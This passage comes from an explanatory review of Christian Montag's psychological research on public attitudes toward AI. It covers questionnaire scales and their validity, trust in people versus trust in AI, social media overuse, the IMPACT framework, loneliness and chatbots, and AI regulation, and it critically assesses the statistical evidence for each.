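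The two attitudes may therefore look more or less separate depending on the questions. The AIAI's questions cover particular hopes and worries, such as better healthcare and the loss of privacy, and a person can easily have both. When the question is about AI as a whole, most people lean toward either acceptance or fear. It still makes sense to keep the ATAI's two scores, because Acceptance predicted people's willingness to use AI products much better than Fear did. But the scores overlap too much for researchers to treat them as independent.

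The single questions also worked well as substitutes for the scale. In the larger sample, the positive question correlated with Acceptance at about 0.8, and the negative question correlated with Fear at between 0.63 and 0.72. A survey with room for only two questions about AI could use these and lose fairly little.

### Is "AI" too vague a word?

Another objection is that people who rate their trust in "artificial intelligence" may have different things in mind. Montag accepts that one person might picture the Terminator and another a voice assistant. The 2022 paper acknowledged that this could have made its results less clear. He replies that general attitudes are still informative because they correlate with people's trust in, or use of, particular products, including ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot.

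This is a reasonable defence of asking the general question, but part of the evidence for it is weak. Montag and Ali found that all their measures of attitudes correlated with trust in ChatGPT. In the smaller sample, the ATAI's Acceptance score was the best predictor; in the larger one, several measures contributed. But half of the Acceptance score comes from rating the statement "I trust artificial intelligence", and people who trust AI in general are almost bound to trust ChatGPT more, since it is an example of AI. The 2021 paper left out its trust ratings because of this overlap. That paper's results on willingness to use products are better evidence for Montag's reply.

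Even a question that predicts behaviour can change meaning over time. When Sindermann and her colleagues wrote the scale, they gave Siri and Alexa as examples of everyday AI, but many people now think of chatbots first. If average Acceptance has risen since then, people may like AI more, or they may be rating something different.

The ATTARI-12 reduces the problem by explaining what AI is before people answer, but its questions are still about AI in general. Gnambs and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on that questionnaire, acknowledged this and studied attitudes toward AI in work, healthcare and education. Montag's later IMPACT framework also includes the area of use among the things that shape people's response to AI.

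### Versions for chatbots

Another solution is to name the technology. In *Developing and Validating the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, Liebherr and colleagues (2025) adapted the ATAI to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produced two five-item scales and tested them with 526 British adults aged 18 to 45. One covers language models in general ("I trust them") and the other covers the model the person uses most ("I trust it").

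Montag and Ali worked on the Chinese version. In *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* (2026), AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues tested both scales with 576 Chinese users. The two-score model fitted much better than it had in China in 2021, with RMSEA values of 0.090 and 0.078. The job-loss statement also did better, with loadings of about 0.5, but this time "I fear them" loaded weakly, at 0.47. The translation may have contributed, since it uses a different Chinese verb for "fear" than the original scale does.

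Reliability was about 0.74 for Acceptance and 0.54 for Fear. AlShakhsi and colleagues say in their abstract that Acceptance had the low value because it has only two statements, but their detailed results show that the low value was for Fear.

They found that the scales worked the same way for frequent and less frequent users, and that they met the strict requirement the ATAI had failed across countries. They did not test whether the scales work the same way in China and Britain, so comparing average scores between the two countries would face the same problem as in 2021.

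It is also unclear how much the new scales add, since people gave much the same answers about language models as about AI, at least in this sample. Acceptance of language models correlated with Acceptance on the original ATAI at 0.81, and the two Fear scores correlated at 0.73. With reliabilities this low, the correlations should be only about 0.6 to 0.7 even if the scales measured exactly the same thing, so the nearly identical wording has probably raised them.

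The sample limits what the results can show about fear because it included only people who used language models, not those who avoid them out of fear. The average rating for "They will destroy humankind" was 1.3 out of 10. When most answers are so close to zero, a scale can barely distinguish people with little fear from those with none. Krägeloh and colleagues had warned about this weakness in very short questionnaires.

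Samples of students, volunteers and chatbot users don't represent a whole population. In *On the need to develop nuanced measures assessing attitudes towards AI*, Montag, Nakov and Ali (2024) called for better measures and for surveys of large, representative samples. A year later, Gnambs and colleagues ran such a survey in Germany. Their sample matched the population on the main social characteristics, and they asked separately about AI at work, in healthcare and in education.

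## What has he found and said about trusting and using AI?

Montag's first study of trust found no sign that people who trust other people also trust AI. His second, with many more participants, found a weak link. Psychologists have studied trust between people for decades, and the more the two kinds of trust overlap, the more of that research they can apply to AI.

### Trust in people and trust in machines

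In the first study, *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023) gave questionnaires and brain scans to 90 men in Chengdu with an average age of 23. The men rated eight statements about trusting other people. They also completed the ATAI scale, which includes the statement "I trust artificial intelligence", and rated their trust in eight products: Google's self-driving car, Siri, Alexa, the robot Pepper and four humanlike androids.

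Men who trusted AI in general tended to trust the products too, but the correlations between these ratings and trust in people were close to zero. Men who trusted people more gave slightly higher ratings to androids that looked Asian, like the men themselves, but this could have been due to chance.

The team then compared the answers with the density of the men's grey matter, the brain tissue that contains most of the nerve cell bodies. A statistical method sorted the tissue into four patterns of regions whose density tended to vary together. One pattern covered the thalamus, the striatum and part of the right frontal lobe. Men who trusted other people more tended to have less dense grey matter in these regions, and the two measures shared about 6 per cent of their variance. None of the four patterns was related to trust in AI. Montag and his colleagues speculated that evolution, or years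 of dealing with other people, shapes the brain in a way that experience with AI has not yet had time to.

The brain finding is fragile. Its p-value was about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing four patterns. An earlier American study using the same trust questionnaire found the opposite, with more grey matter in trusting people, and in different regions.

The finding of no link between the two kinds of trust is also uncertain. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 90 people would fail to detect it about half the time. The participants were all young men in one Chinese city, and none of the products was a chatbot like ChatGPT. Montag told Dolan (2023), in *Neuroimaging study finds trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence*, that the two kinds of trust seemed to be "very different topics", but he called the findings preliminary.

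The second study had a different result. Montag, Becker and Li (2024), in *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*, surveyed 535 people in Singapore and 954 in Germany. In both countries, people who trusted others more also trusted AI more. The link was small in Germany and moderate in Singapore, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, or about 4 to 10 per cent shared variance. Montag and his co-authors concluded that the two kinds of trust overlap only a little, and that the overlap depends on culture. The Chengdu sample could have been too small to detect a link as weak as the German one. But the samples also differed in age, sex and country, so sample size may not fully explain the different results.

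The three acknowledged that the link may differ for particular products. Kraus and colleagues had found that people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more, according to the review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*.

Montag's trust studies rely on self-report, so they don't establish how people would behave. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trust, trusting behaviour, and whether the AI deserves to be trusted. For example, someone may say they distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice. Montag's team recommended that future studies use the trust game, in which players decide how much money to give a partner who may keep it.

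### Why countries differ from individuals

Comparing countries gives the opposite result. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) combined the World Values Survey with a global survey on AI by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Across 38 countries, people tended to trust AI more where they trusted each other less. The correlation was −0.346, which means the two kinds of trust shared 12 per cent of their variance.

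This can be true even if trusting individuals are more likely to trust AI. For example, people in one country might rate their trust in others between 6 and 8 out of 10 and their trust in AI between 3 and 5. In a second country, the ratings might be 2 to 4 for people and 5 to 7 for AI. Within each country, those who trust people most may also trust AI most, even though people in the first country trust others more and AI less than people in the second.

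The causes could differ between the two levels. Some individuals are more trusting than their neighbours, and this may extend to machines. Corruption, by contrast, affects everyone in a country. If officials take bribes, even a trusting person may prefer a decision by software. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, cite research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms to human decision-makers.

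The 38-country study favours a similar explanation, that AI makes up for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy. But the evidence is thin. With only 38 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.60. Countries also differ in wealth, population age and experience with AI, any of which might affect both kinds of trust.

The link between individuals' trust in other people and their trust in AI isn't positive everywhere, either. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which people who trusted others less were more likely to trust AI, because they saw it as objective and accurate. Germany and Singapore both have relatively little corruption, so Montag's results can't show whether distrustful people turn to AI in places where officials are less honest. In their own study of China and the United States, Zhang and colleagues found that people in both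 countries trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than they trusted strangers.

### Enjoying AI

Montag has also studied what he calls "AI well-being", the positive feelings and thoughts people have when they use AI. To measure it, he and Jon Elhai, a psychologist at the University of Toledo in Ohio, developed a questionnaire about how happy, excited, delighted and satisfied people feel when they interact with an AI system (Montag and Elhai, 2025, *Introduction of the AI-Interaction Positivity Scale*). The first version was in German, and an English one soon followed, according to the University of Macau (2025).

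People who scored higher on the scale trusted ChatGPT more. In his essay for the University of Macau's magazine, Montag suggests that enjoying AI may increase trust in it. But the study was cross-sectional, so it can't rule out that people enjoy ChatGPT because they already trust it, or that useful answers lead to both.

The scores also correlated moderately to strongly with attitudes toward AI. Montag doesn't find this surprising. He thinks attitude questionnaires mostly capture what people think about AI, while the new scale mostly captures what they feel. He considers the extra trust good only if the AI system is benevolent, since people can also enjoy a product that serves them badly.

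### Positive attitudes and social media

In *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, Montag and Elhai (2025) investigated whether liking AI has a downside. They expected people who accepted AI more to have more trouble controlling their social media use, because social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, partly to keep people online for longer.

Montag and Elhai analysed answers from 1,048 adults, with an average age of 45, from the same German survey as the 2024 trust study. They matched the 92 adults who did not use social media with 92 users of the same sex and similar age and education. On a scale from 2 to 10, the users' average Acceptance score was 6.1 and the non-users' was 5.3, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

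The 956 users also rated six statements about signs of problematic use, such as difficulty cutting back. The table shows how strongly their scores correlated with their attitudes and their estimated time on social media, after adjustment for age.

| Correlation with problematic use | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Fear of AI | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Time on social media | 0.35 | 0.29 |

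Acceptance shared about 7 per cent of its variance with problematic use among men and just over 1 per cent among women. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Most participants had few problems, though. The average score was 13 on a scale from 6 to 30, and the questionnaire can't diagnose a disorder.

Montag and Elhai also tested a possible explanation, that people who like AI spend more time on social media and the extra time leads to problems. Even if the causes run in that order, time on social media accounted for only about 13 per cent of the link between Acceptance and problematic use.

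The data are cross-sectional, so they can't show whether the positive attitudes or the overuse came first. Heavy users might come to like AI because they enjoy what it recommends. General enthusiasm for technology might explain both the attitudes and the overuse, as Montag and Elhai acknowledge, especially since many people don't know that AI selects their posts. A habit of agreeing with statements could also contribute. Among men, both Acceptance and Fear rose slightly with problematic use, although men with higher Acceptance usually had lower Fear.

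In his magazine essay, Montag claims more than these results support. He writes that the study shows how overreliance could result in addictive behaviour toward AI, but he and Elhai measured neither reliance on AI nor excessive use of it. He was more careful when he spoke to Dolan (2025) for *Positive attitudes toward AI linked to problematic social media use*. There he called the work exploratory and said the possible harm was limited to men. He also said that people need some positive attitude toward benevolent AI, because it will change their lives and they should prepare to use it.

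Montag and his co-authors asked 402 German-speaking users directly how much they depend on AI (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026, *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale*). Their scale distinguishes dependence on a chatbot for tasks and decisions from dependence on it as a companion.

### The IMPACT framework

Montag's results vary with the country, the product and the sex of the participants. In *Considering the IMPACT framework*, Montag, Nakov and Ali (2024) tried to organize such influences. Preslav Nakov is a computer scientist at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and Raian Ali works at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. The "I" in IMPACT stands for the interplay of the other five parts. The last column of the table applies those five parts to an imaginary chatbot that advises patients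 about their medicines.

| Part | What it covers | The medicine chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | What kind of system it is, and how interactive or autonomous | Patients may accept information from it but not want it to change a dose by itself. |
| Person | Age, gender, personality and confidence with technology | A patient who feels unsure with computers may give up on it. |
| Area | The product or the field in which people use it | A mistake about medicine matters more than a bad film recommendation. |
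| Country or culture | Customs, shared attitudes and regulation | Patients may trust it more where regulators check such tools. |
| Transparency | How well people can understand the system | Patients may trust its advice more if it explains its reasons. |

Trust is hard to predict because the chatbot's characteristics interact with the patient's. A detailed explanation might reassure a confident patient but overwhelm an anxious one, so transparency alone would not determine whether either trusts the chatbot.

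The framework is useful as a checklist. A researcher comparing the trust studies of 2023 and 2024, for instance, would see that the people, products and countries had all changed. But IMPACT includes no predictions about which change would matter most or how large its effect would be. Almost any result would fit the framework, which makes it hard to test.

Montag, Xu and Ali (2026), in *Shaping attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, combined IMPACT with a rival model of how people form attitudes toward AI, called the Five-Factor-Model (not to be confused with the Big Five personality traits). Other researchers had developed that model independently, according to the University of Macau (2026), so where the two agree, neither group can have copied the other. But it is much easier to agree that personality or culture matters than to agree on how much.

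### Can AI relieve loneliness?

Montag doubts that AI can be a lasting remedy for loneliness, as he argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* with Becker and Michiel Spapé, a colleague in Macau. The three reviewed research on social touch and concluded that people in distress need direct contact with others, according to the University of Macau's 2025 announcement of the article. Montag says lonely people long for someone close to be physically present, and that chatbots, which communicate mostly by text, can hardly imitate this.

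According to the University of Macau, the three also cite cases of people who took their own lives after becoming over-reliant on chatbots. They still see great potential for AI in psychological crises when no human is available, if developers make it safer first. They don't want governments to treat AI as a reason to spend less on communities and human support.

The argument from touch has limits, because a phone call to a friend also involves no touch and can still make someone feel less alone. For some people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no company.

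The psychologist Paul Bloom and three co-authors argued in an earlier paper that AI can in some ways be better company than many real people. But in Bloom (2025), *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, he worries that if AI did relieve loneliness, people would miss the ways its discomfort shapes them. Pereira (2025) reports that Bloom sees real benefits for the elderly and for people with cognitive impairments. Montag objects that chatbots can't meet the need for company, while Bloom fears they may meet it well enough for people to stop looking for anyone else.

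Wang and colleagues found that chatbots using cognitive behavioural therapy methods reduced depression and loneliness among Chinese students in the short term, according to an article from BzKJ, Germany's agency for protecting young people in the media. The review *Human 2.0?* also found some short-term improvements in well-being from AI programmes designed for that purpose.

Longer studies are less encouraging. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so seemed to make them lonelier over time. Following people for a year gives better evidence about the order of events than a single survey, but without an experiment, something else could still have caused both the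 chatbot use and the loneliness. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a six-month study, found that the effects on well-being depended on what people used ChatGPT for, and recommended presenting it as an assistant, not a substitute for human company.

So far, the evidence fits Montag's doubts about a lasting remedy better than it would fit a claim that chatbots don't help at all.

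### Thinking, jobs and regulation

Montag also warns about "cognitive outsourcing", or leaving mental work to AI. In the University of Macau's profile, he argues that relying on AI too much may weaken people's thinking and decision-making, and that abilities they stop using may decline. This is plausible but he hasn't yet shown it. In his magazine essay, he refers readers to the social media study, which didn't test anyone's thinking. The experiments and brain scans his team is running in Macau should provide more relevant evidence, especially if they follow the same people over time. Relying on AI too little also has drawbacks because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people who distrust a good system lose its benefits.

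Montag argues in his magazine essay that AI itself doesn't destroy jobs, and blames "the way humans choose to use it". He wants governments to find out whether their citizens have the skills to use AI. Employers do decide whether to use it to replace workers or to help them, but a company whose competitors have cut their costs with AI may not have much of a choice. Montag's own questionnaire asks people whether AI "will cause many job losses", which is wording he now rejects. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, the wave of job losses attributed to AI has not yet begun in Europe. If so, that fits Montag's view that the technology alone doesn't determine the outcome, though the losses may come later.

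Montag holds that lawyers and engineers can't regulate AI on their own. His University of Macau CV lists a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "Successful implementation of the EU AI Act requires interdisciplinary efforts", written with the legal scholar Michèle Finck. For example, lawyers can interpret the act's ban on harmful manipulation by AI, but they need psychologists to help establish whether a system has distorted people's decisions, and computer scientists to explain how it did so.

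Such cooperation is difficult in practice. In *Bringing computer and social/psychological/medical sciences together*, Montag, Rahman and colleagues note that the disciplines have different research and publication traditions and differ in how closely they examine software, knowledge and methods.

Montag is more reserved about the gravest dangers. His magazine essay mentions two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about AI, and Yann LeCun, who is more optimistic, without siding with either. He has also studied people who may be too optimistic. With Peter Schulz and others, he introduced the term "AI pessimism aversion" in *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) for a rosy view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers.

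In an international sample of 543 people, this tendency overlapped strongly with ordinary positive and negative attitudes toward AI. People who felt in control of their own lives were more positive about AI, partly because they were more prone to this optimism. Surprisingly, people who disliked risk were about as prone to it as anyone else. The strong overlap makes it hard to tell excessive optimism from ordinary enthusiasm. Researchers would also need to know how dangerous AI is before they could call someone's optimism excessive.
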